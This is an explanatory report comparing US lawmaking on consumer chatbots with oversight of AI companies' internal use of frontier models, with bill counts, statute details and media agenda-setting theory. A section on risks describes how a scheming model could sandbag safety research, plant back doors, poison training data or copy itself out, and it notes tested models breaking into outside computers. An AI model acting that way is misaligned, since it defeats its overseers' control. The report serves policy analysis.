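# Regulatory attention to consumer chatbots and to AI companies' internal use of their models

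## What is internal use of AI, and what is the claim about regulation?

Internal use of AI is the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it, while nobody outside has access. The leading AI companies all do this. Their staff usually use the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude before the public does, and some models never go on sale.

Most AI laws deal with products, and in 2025 researchers began to argue that this leaves a gap. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, that policymakers already concentrate on released systems, and that delay in looking further "enables a serious blind spot". Kwon and Casper (2026) hinted at a reason in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, noting that release is "far more visible to the public and lawmakers". Because chatbots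 are the most visible AI product, these observations lead to a political claim that the visibility of chatbots draws lawmakers away from what AI companies do with their strongest models in private. This combines three claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Laws usually define frontier models by how much computation was used to train them.

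External deployment, or release, means making a model available to customers, partners or the public. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is using a released model, and so is a bank that pays to connect the same model to its customer service. Internal deployment, or internal use, includes an engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, using an unreleased version of Claude to find a fault in the company's code. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal use from development as well as from release. A model still in training is not yet in internal use, which begins when the model starts doing work the company wants done.

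An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction. For example, an agent searches for a flight, compares prices, fills in the form and pays, whereas an ordinary chatbot just suggests the flight. Many legislators worry about companion chatbots, which their makers design to keep up a personal or emotional relationship with the user. An example is an app whose character asks every evening how the user's day went.

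In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of developing AI, such as writing training code, running experiments and choosing the next ones. A researcher might leave an agent to test twenty variants of a training method overnight and find them ranked in the morning, with a plan for the next batch. If the improved systems then make further improvements, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about the most advanced case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

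### How internal use differs from release

Released chatbots have safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and limits on use. The company's own staff can often work without them. According to Kwon and Casper, frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, because these versions are more useful for research. The company knows who its internal users are and accepts the extra risk.

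Employees may also have more access to a model than customers, who use it through a limited interface that the company meters and logs. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, change which tools it can use, or set one AI system to direct several others. The model itself may be able to do things that no customer's chatbot can, such as read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. This access allows companies to use a model for work on confidential strategy or detailed records of user behaviour, and several companies use their models to help develop the next ones. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

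Outsiders also learn about a released product when users complain, journalists try it, academics test it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens with a model that has no outside users, so regulators know only what the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper point out that this is circular, because regulators need information to oversee the company but would need oversight powers to compel the company to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before they test anything on people.

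Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities of the kind that help with cyberattacks, internally before announcing it publicly. The company gave its staff access to an early version on February 24, 2026, after an alignment review, which is a check for behaviour that the developers did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, is dated April 7, 42 days later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, also reports at least six weeks of internal use before the public announcement, and describes a gap of weeks or months as normal for frontier models.

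The review of Mythos Preview before wider internal use lasted 24 hours, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model and the company was monitoring it. During those six weeks, almost no one outside Anthropic was able to examine the model.

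Some models may never be released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, its best model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as having no current plans to release it. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. A law that applies only on release would not cover Model 2 unless Anthropic released it, however much staff used it.

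### The risks

Stix and colleagues first discuss loss of control. In their scenario, a company doesn't notice that its model is scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company uses the model for AI research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers, and the model uses that position to gain access and resources. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview divides this kind of scenario into six pathways. The model might do deliberately weak work across safety research, or undermine particular pieces of it. It might leave back doors in code to help later misaligned models, or poison the data that will train them. It might copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. Most of these pathways make sense only for a model used inside an AI company.

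Insiders can also pose a threat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney and Maheshwari, 2026), the full guide behind the summary by Maheshwari and colleagues, proposes that companies assess insiders and misbehaving AI by the same three factors: means, motive and opportunity. An employee with the right permissions could use an unrestricted model to cause harm. Someone could also steal a model by copying its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes it up, and would then have the model without the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the security of the weights among the company's protective measures for internal use.

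Another concern is speed. If AI does the scarcest work in an AI company, the leading company can use its advantage to get further ahead. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic and expect it to tempt companies to release less. In the most extreme scenario they imagine, an "intelligence explosion" inside one firm gives it so much power, undetected, that it threatens democratic institutions. Kwon and Casper make the more modest point that internal use comes before every product, which one can accept while doubting that scenario. What a company does with its private models this year determines what the public gets next year and how soon.

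These are arguments about what could happen. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no public evidence showed whether companies ran their internal systems with little scrutiny. But in 2026, several companies disclosed that models being tested had broken into outsiders' computers.

### How much AI research is already automated

Anthropic publishes the most on this, so most of the figures are about Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the company reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Tom's Hardware also reports results from the company's internal tests. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of making training code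 run faster, the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate that increase. The estimate uses a standard formula from economics, in which output is code raised to the power β, times everything else raised to the power 1 − β, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was half and AI helps only with code, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher.

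Research also needs computing power, which AI help does not increase. Kwa adopts Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing to the power 0.45. If that is right, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive.

The weak point is the figure of eight, because AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for that with a middle value, and allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the gain per researcher to about 2. Staff may also write code of little use because writing it has become easy or fun. Kwa settles on 2.5 as a central estimate and says that others at METR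 disagree. Asking the researchers would not settle the question, because developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Better evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, which are the ones where AI does best. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges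 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

AI speeds up the research a great deal, but people still direct it. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved. On an open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that run for several weeks.

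Much less is public about the other companies. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's internal goals of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, but these goals don't measure current use. According to Stix and colleagues, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI by 2024, but that figure is too old to be much of a guide to the present.

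### Evidence that the risk is low

The best evidence on the other side comes from people who have looked inside an AI company. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". METR then reviewed the argument behind that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Catastrophic harm here means something like mass casualties, and US state laws on frontier models set thresholds for it in deaths or damage.

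Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic had argued, among other things, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A low rating based on limited capability stops applying once the models become capable enough, and two weeks later METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace.

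The pattern was similar for automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

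These reviews also show that internal use is less hidden from outsiders than it was when Apollo Research wrote about it. Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents working inside them. But outsiders see only what the company agrees to show. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors.

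In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A lawmaker who read only the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

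### Three claims in one

The simplest part of the claim about regulation is that chatbots get more attention than frontier models, and internal use gets the least. This would gain support if the same legislatures, over the same period, produced many more bills, laws and hearings on chatbots than on frontier models, with an even larger gap between chatbots and internal use. Roughly equal numbers would count against it, as would a wide gap in bills that disappears among the laws that pass.

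Even a wide gap between the numbers for chatbots and internal use does not by itself show that lawmakers are neglecting internal use. That depends on what the numbers should be, and there is little reason to expect them to be equal. Many companies offer chatbots, and a very large public uses them. Internal use of frontier models involves only a handful of firms, and one good statute could cover them all. Someone who accepts METR's judgement that the risk was low in July 2026 might also think lawmakers have their priorities about right.

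It is harder to show that visibility causes the unevenness. Political scientists call an issue's prominence in the minds of the public and lawmakers its salience, and they call a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue up the agenda a focusing event. If visibility is the cause, we would expect lawmakers to pay little attention to internal use while it stays hidden and much more once an incident inside a company becomes public, as one did in 2026.

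Chatbots differ from internal use in more than visibility. They have identifiable victims, some of them children. State legislatures have long experience with consumer protection and almost none with supervising research laboratories. A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine is also easy to draft. If regulatory attention follows these differences even where visibility is the same, visibility is not the cause, or not the main one. California's frontier law is already some evidence against the simple version of the claim, because it covers internal use and the governor signed it in September 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents.

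The last part of the claim, crowding out, is that attention to one issue reduces attention to another. Uneven attention alone does not show this, because a legislature that passed thirty chatbot laws and one frontier law might have passed only one frontier law even if chatbots did not exist. Showing crowding out requires identifying a scarce resource that both subjects draw on, such as committee time or the few staff who understand the technology, and finding frontier bills that stalled because chatbot bills used it up. It counts against crowding out if both kinds of bill rise together, if the same sponsors carry both, or if a frontier bill dies for unrelated reasons, such as industry opposition, a veto or the prospect of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Nobody can observe the same legislature without chatbots, so the best available evidence comes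 from comparing different states and different years.

Crowding out does not depend on visibility, either. Parents could lobby so hard that a committee spends all its time on chatbots and none on internal use.

### Measuring attention

Regulatory attention cannot be measured directly, so anyone who tests these claims has to count a proxy for it. Five proxies are available.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
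|---|---|---|
| News stories | How often a subject reaches the public | Whether lawmakers read or acted on them; reprints inflate the count |
| Bills introduced | What individual legislators want to put their names to | Most bills die, a bill costs its sponsor little, and states copy one another's texts |
| Enacted laws | What a whole legislature could agree on | Breadth, since a narrow law and a sweeping one each count as one; vetoed bills disappear |
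| Hearings | Where committees spend their time | Closed briefings, and discussion that strays from the title of the hearing |
| Duties in statutes | What companies must actually do | Whether anyone enforces the duty, or could detect a breach |

News counts are the easiest to get wrong. When METR published its November assessment, a San Diego television station ran Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report. A simple count would include every such reprint as a separate story. Search terms, by contrast, inflate the count for consumer chatbots, because a search for "ChatGPT" also returns stories about OpenAI's research.

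Duties in statutes come closest to what the argument is about, but they take the most work to assess because someone has to read each law to find its trigger, the event that makes a duty apply. If one law requires a safety test before release to a third party and another requires the same test before any use, only the second would cover a model like Model 2. The wording can also make it hard to tell how much a duty matters. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York frontier laws both mention internal use, but neither defines "extensively", a word on which coverage partly depends.

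## How much lawmaking do chatbots get compared with frontier AI?

US state legislators introduced about 126 bills on chatbots in 2026 and only a handful on frontier models. In the first half of the year they passed 14 chatbot laws and one frontier law. The gap is smaller when counted by state, as only four or five times as many states have a chatbot law as have a frontier law. In 2025 the gap was small, and under a narrow definition of a chatbot law there was no gap.

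### Counting the chatbot bills

In February 2026 the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states, according to *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Baker Botts. A month later the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 bills in 34 states, about half of them on companion chatbots. By November the forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted "nearly 126" in 37 states. Some of the increase from 78 to 98 may be due to the two organisations defining chatbot bills differently.

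Counts of enacted laws vary more, mostly because sources define chatbot laws differently. For 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum names five states with chatbot laws: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. It leaves out Illinois and Nevada, which restricted the use of AI in therapy without defining chatbots. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, a New York University review (Brennen 2026), names only California and New York, because the other states did not pass laws on companion chatbots.

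Sources from mid-2026 usually count 11 or 12 states with chatbot laws. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 in June, when a Hawaii bill was awaiting the governor's signature. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), from about the same time, gave a total of 12 but named the same 11 states and also described Hawaii's bill as unsigned. It dated all the laws to 2026, although California's was a year old. Hawaii's governor then signed the bill, bringing the count to 12 by September 1, as *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) confirmed. Nine of the 12 laws do not take effect until 2027.

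Tobey and colleagues count only companion chatbot laws. They mention at least eight more state laws that deal solely with mental health chatbots, which would make the total much higher if included. The August version of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker (Gluck and Fryc 2026) uses a middle definition, counting any law that explicitly covers chatbots. It lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, which are the twelve states with companion chatbot laws plus Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Brennen counts 14 laws passed in 2026 by July 1, but includes laws "similar" to companion chatbot laws.

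Two states that already had chatbot laws passed stronger ones in the autumn. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills in September that included limits on chatbot sessions. California developers must also assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. On October 28, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, such as flattery and claims to have emotions. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes both states' laws. The new laws bring the total on Gluck and Fryc's definition to at least 18, still in 15 states.

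### Counting the frontier bills

Three states have frontier AI laws, all aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Sources disagree about which states belong on this short list. Engine, a group that represents startups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a Connecticut law regulates frontier developers. Brennen explains that Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections for frontier companies from the New York and California model, and left out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits. The map in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) marks New Jersey as having passed a law by May. But Engine and Davis Wright Tremaine both treat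 Illinois as the third state, and in July Brennen knew of only one state that was about to enact a frontier law in 2026.

None of these trackers gives a total for frontier bills introduced. Brennen says "a handful of states" introduced bills in 2026 similar to the California and New York laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. A state can have more than one such bill, so five to ten bills is a reasonable guess, and the ratios below use that range.

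Bills and laws that deal only with internal use are even harder to find. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) has a category called "Employment and Internal Company Use", but it covers hiring, AI in ordinary workplaces and lost jobs. The entry closest to AI companies' internal use is a bill to protect whistleblowers who report AI security problems.

### Working out the ratios

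Chatbot bills and frontier AI bills are both small shares of AI legislation. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine. If 126 of those were about chatbots, they made up about 8% of the total. A guess of five to ten frontier bills would put their share at 0.3% to 0.7%, or one for every 13 to 25 chatbot bills. Even if there were twenty frontier bills, there would still be about six times as many chatbot bills.

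Brennen counted 109 AI laws enacted between January 1 and July 1, 2026. Fourteen of them, about 13%, were chatbot laws. None were frontier laws, but adding Illinois's frontier law would make it one of 110, or 0.9%.

| Measure | Chatbots | Frontier models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bills introduced in 2026 | About 126 | 5 to 10 (a guess) | 13:1 to 25:1 |
| State laws passed in the first half of 2026 | 14 | 1 | 14:1 |
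| States with a law by the end of October 2026 | 12 (companion chatbots) or 15 (any chatbot) | 3 | 4:1 or 5:1 |
| States that passed a law in 2025, any chatbot | 5 | 2 | 2.5:1 |
| States that passed a law in 2025, companion chatbots only | 2 | 2 | 1:1 |

The 2025 rows don't fit well with the simple explanation that chatbots get more laws because people can see them. Two states passed companion chatbot laws that year, and the same two passed frontier laws, even though ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 and companion apps were already popular. Nearly all of the gap in enacted laws opened in 2026, so its cause must be something that changed between the two years, not the mere fact that people can see chatbots.

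The gap also seems to come mostly from which bills legislators introduce, not from which ones pass. Fourteen of the 100 to 126 chatbot bills became law, a rate of 11% to 14%. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 144 laws from 1,208 AI bills in 2025 (12%) and 99 from 634 in 2024 (16%), so chatbot bills pass about as often as AI bills in general. One frontier law from five to ten bills is a rate of 10% to 20%. A single law is too few for a reliable rate, but these figures don't suggest that frontier bills fail more often than chatbot bills.

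### What the ratios can't show

Many of the chatbot bills are near-copies of one another. Bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow California's law (NPR, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026), and Idaho's closely follows Nebraska's (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Eichen and Leong find that all twelve companion laws share one basic structure, with a few requirements for all users and extra protections for minors, and that they differ most in which chatbots they cover. If we count designs instead of states, the twelve laws amount to perhaps two or three. The three frontier laws amount to one, because Illinois also copied its definitions and thresholds from California and New York, so the ratio is only two or three to one.

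Some of the copying comes from technology companies rather than legislators. NPR reports that these companies had heavy input into many of the state bills, and that some of the laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. A bill that a company helped write to protect its product adds one to the count of chatbot bills, just as a strict bill does.

The most serious problem is that one frontier law can do much more than one chatbot law. Oregon's chatbot law protects people in Oregon, but a teenager in Ohio benefits only if the company chooses to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Baker Botts suggests companies do. But if a frontier developer changes how it tests a model because of California's law, everyone the model might harm benefits, wherever they live. The second and third states to pass a frontier law therefore add less than the first, especially if they copy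 it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three frontier laws together as a de facto national standard. OpenAI had opposed earlier efforts of this kind but endorsed the Illinois bill. According to Engine, OpenAI called the result a sort of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the rule for the country.

Bills that never had a chance also inflate the count. Gluck and Fryc list only bills that passed at least one chamber, and their August list has 27 state entries from the 2026 sessions. Since 98 to 126 chatbot bills were introduced, roughly three quarters never passed a chamber. By August, 11 of the 27 had become law and nine were dead, including one that Arizona's governor vetoed. Some of the bills introduced are also duplicates, because legislators in the two chambers often introduce versions of the same bill. Washington, for example, had a House bill and a Senate bill on companion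 chatbots, and only the House bill became law.

The chatbot laws vary widely in strength. Tennessee passed a law that, according to Engine, makes it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support and allows damages of $150,000. Baker Botts puts the sentence for such a felony at 15 to 60 years. In the same session, Tennessee passed another chatbot law that only orders a study. Maine's 2025 law only requires businesses to tell consumers when they are talking to AI.

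Counts of bills also leave out ballot initiatives. After Governor Newsom vetoed a strict California bill on children and chatbots in 2025, its backers turned it into an initiative.

Most of these problems make the gap look bigger than it is, though some make it look smaller. The ratio of 13 or 25 to one for bills is good evidence that far more legislators want to sponsor chatbot bills than frontier AI bills, but it is nearly useless as a measure of how much protection the public gets from each kind of risk.

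### The model chatbot law: California's SB 243

SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any "operator", meaning a person or company that makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A small firm that builds a companion app on another company's model counts as an operator.

California's statute, as given in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. New York's 2025 law instead bases its definition on how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it remembers the user or starts emotional conversations unprompted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes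 California's definition as slightly broader for that reason.

It is unclear how far the definition extends beyond products marketed as companions. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can chat with a lonely person every evening, but an analysis by the California Legislature contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products such as Replika and Character.AI, which their makers market as companions. If a user sued a company that sells a general assistant, the user could cite the wording of the definition and the company could cite that analysis.

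An operator's duties depend on who the user is:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial.
- If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must say that the user is talking to AI, and repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
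- For all users, it must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which includes referring the user to a crisis service.

So a 15-year-old who talks to a character from four o'clock until eight would see one reminder, at seven. If the operator doesn't know the user's age, that reminder might not appear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, none of the 2025 chatbot laws set up robust age verification.

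Each year the operator must also describe its protocols to California's Office of Suicide Prevention and report how many crisis referrals it made. Users can sue for damages of $1,000 per violation. Baker Botts considers the risk of lawsuits manageable for a company that follows the procedures and keeps records. Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue.

According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 draft of the bill would have required regular independent audits. It would also have required operators to report how often their chatbots were the first to bring up suicide. The final law instead requires them to report referrals, which measures how often the safeguard worked but not how often the product caused the problem. The legislature also dropped the audits, which California did not restore until the law of September 2026.

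### What SB 243 excludes

The July draft excluded only bots that a business uses for customer service. Under the final text, a bot is not a companion chatbot if its only uses are customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance. The final text separately excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game.

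These exclusions exempt most business uses of AI. A bank's help-desk bot is exempt, as is an agent that checks a retailer's invoices. An unreleased version of Claude that Anthropic's staff use to write training code and plan experiments is also exempt, because that is internal research and probably an operational purpose. The word "only" limits the exclusions somewhat. A company that offers the same bot to the public for conversation can't rely on them just because its engineers use it too. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bills leave such mixed uses unresolved.

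SB 243 is a consumer protection law, and its remedies only make sense for consumers. Its exclusions are obviously meant to spare ordinary firms from putting companion warnings on office software, so the exclusion for "internal research" should not be treated as a loophole that AI companies found for their most dangerous work. If the legislature had deleted that exclusion, an Anthropic engineer might get a notice that Claude is not a person, and a crisis referral if the conversation called for one. Neither would do anything about a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself out of the company.

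Other states made the same distinction. Eleven of the twelve companion laws, all but Hawaii's, exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions, according to Tobey and colleagues. MultiState lists internal enterprise systems and developer tools among the usual exemptions. The broadest laws, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, apply to conversational AI whether or not its makers designed it as a companion, but Eichen and Leong note that these laws cover only services open to the general public. More companion laws with the same limits would not increase oversight of AI companies' internal use of their models.

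### The federal chatbot bills

Congress also has several chatbot bills. Steptoe listed seven in June 2026, and Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that senators introduced another, the SAFE KIDS Act, on June 23. Some of these overlap, since one bill on Steptoe's list, a House package, contains another.

The strictest, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026.

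The committee narrowed the bill before approving it. Roll Call reported that an amendment limited age verification to companion chatbots; the earlier text had also covered general models. The amendment also softened the criminal provision, which had applied to any company offering a chatbot that posed a risk of having sexual conversations with minors.

The CHATBOT Act, led by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, takes a gentler approach that relies on parents. AI companies would have to build family accounts for children under 13, with parental consent, strict default settings and tools for parents to monitor use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. Teenagers would need verifiable parental consent, and companies could not use minors' personal data for targeted advertising, according to Steptoe's summary. Gluck and Fryc report that the bill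 had passed committee by August. It applies to a "public-facing" website, service or app whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it does not cover a model that only a company's own staff can use.

A separate House bill, from Representative Kevin Mullin, is also called the CHATBOT Act. It would stop companies from implying that a chatbot holds a professional licence or that a licensed human has checked its answers. Someone searching by name could easily count the two bills as one or attribute the House bill's duties to the Senate bill.

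The bill that has got furthest is the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that the House passed on June 29. It includes the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to AI and not to a licensed professional. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own. The two chambers had not settled their differences by mid-September. NPR reported then that no federal law governed AI systems or the companies that develop them, so Congress had enacted no such law for either chatbots or frontier models.

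### The parties

Regulating chatbots appeals to both parties almost equally. By March, Democrats had introduced 53% of the state chatbot bills and Republicans 46%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Democrats were the lead sponsors of eight of the 16 enacted laws on Gluck and Fryc's August list, and Republicans were the lead sponsors of four. The other four came from committees or a state budget. The GUARD Act's Senate sponsors include Republicans Josh Hawley and Katie Britt and Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Chris Murphy and Mark Warner.

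In the states, Democrats and Republicans have mostly worked on chatbot bills separately. All seven sponsors of California's SB 243 were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), although the final votes were 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. Brennen found that 31% of the AI laws passed in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% in 2025. Republican chatbot bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

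But many more states are now passing companion chatbot laws. In 2025 only two did, both under Democratic control. For the first half of 2026, Brennen counts six states where Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers, and eight where Republicans do. Frontier laws have not spread in this way, and all three are in states that Democrats control.

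## Does news coverage steer lawmakers towards chatbots?

News coverage probably helped get state legislatures to take up chatbots, mainly through a few stories about individual children. The total amount of coverage explains much less. Studies of AI news up to October 2024 found far more coverage of the economy, fraud and disinformation than of people's dependence on chatbots. The worries Americans give in open-ended polls are mostly about lost jobs, lost skills and false information.

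### How coverage could lead to laws

Agenda-setting theory starts with the public, and holds that news has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they conclude. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.97. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they argued that readers learn from the amount and position of news about an issue "how much importance to attach to that issue", an effect they called agenda setting.

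McCombs and Shaw originally studied only one town, one campaign and five issues, so they couldn't tell whether news coverage had influenced voters' priorities or the reverse. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviews three decades of later work, in which researchers also studied which aspects of an issue people notice. With AI, for example, people may think about the technology in general or about a child alone with a chatbot.

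An issue usually needs an event to get into the news. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or shows that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such an event has more effect when an organised group is ready to use it. Environmental groups had wanted a stronger federal oil spill law for years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and Congress passed one the next year.

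A teenager's suicide happens in private, so it doesn't fit this definition until the family sues and makes it public. By the same reasoning, a model's misbehaviour inside an AI company can't be a focusing event before somebody discloses it.

Legislatures then have to find time for the issue. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that committees can work on many subjects at once but a legislature's leaders can deal with only a few. They ignore most warnings for years, and when they do respond to one, they make large changes to catch up. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in US federal spending, where most programmes' budgets barely change from year to year but a few change enormously. The jump from two states with new companion chatbot laws in 2025 to fourteen in half of 2026 looks similar.

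Attention to a danger can also reinforce itself, as Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) describe in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, so each report makes the next more believable. Those with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Activists, journalists and politicians who understand this can start such a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, where they thought the alarm was greater than the evidence of harm justified.

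Their text comes closest of these to the claim about chatbots, because they argued that cascades lead governments to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. But a cascade can also form around a serious danger.

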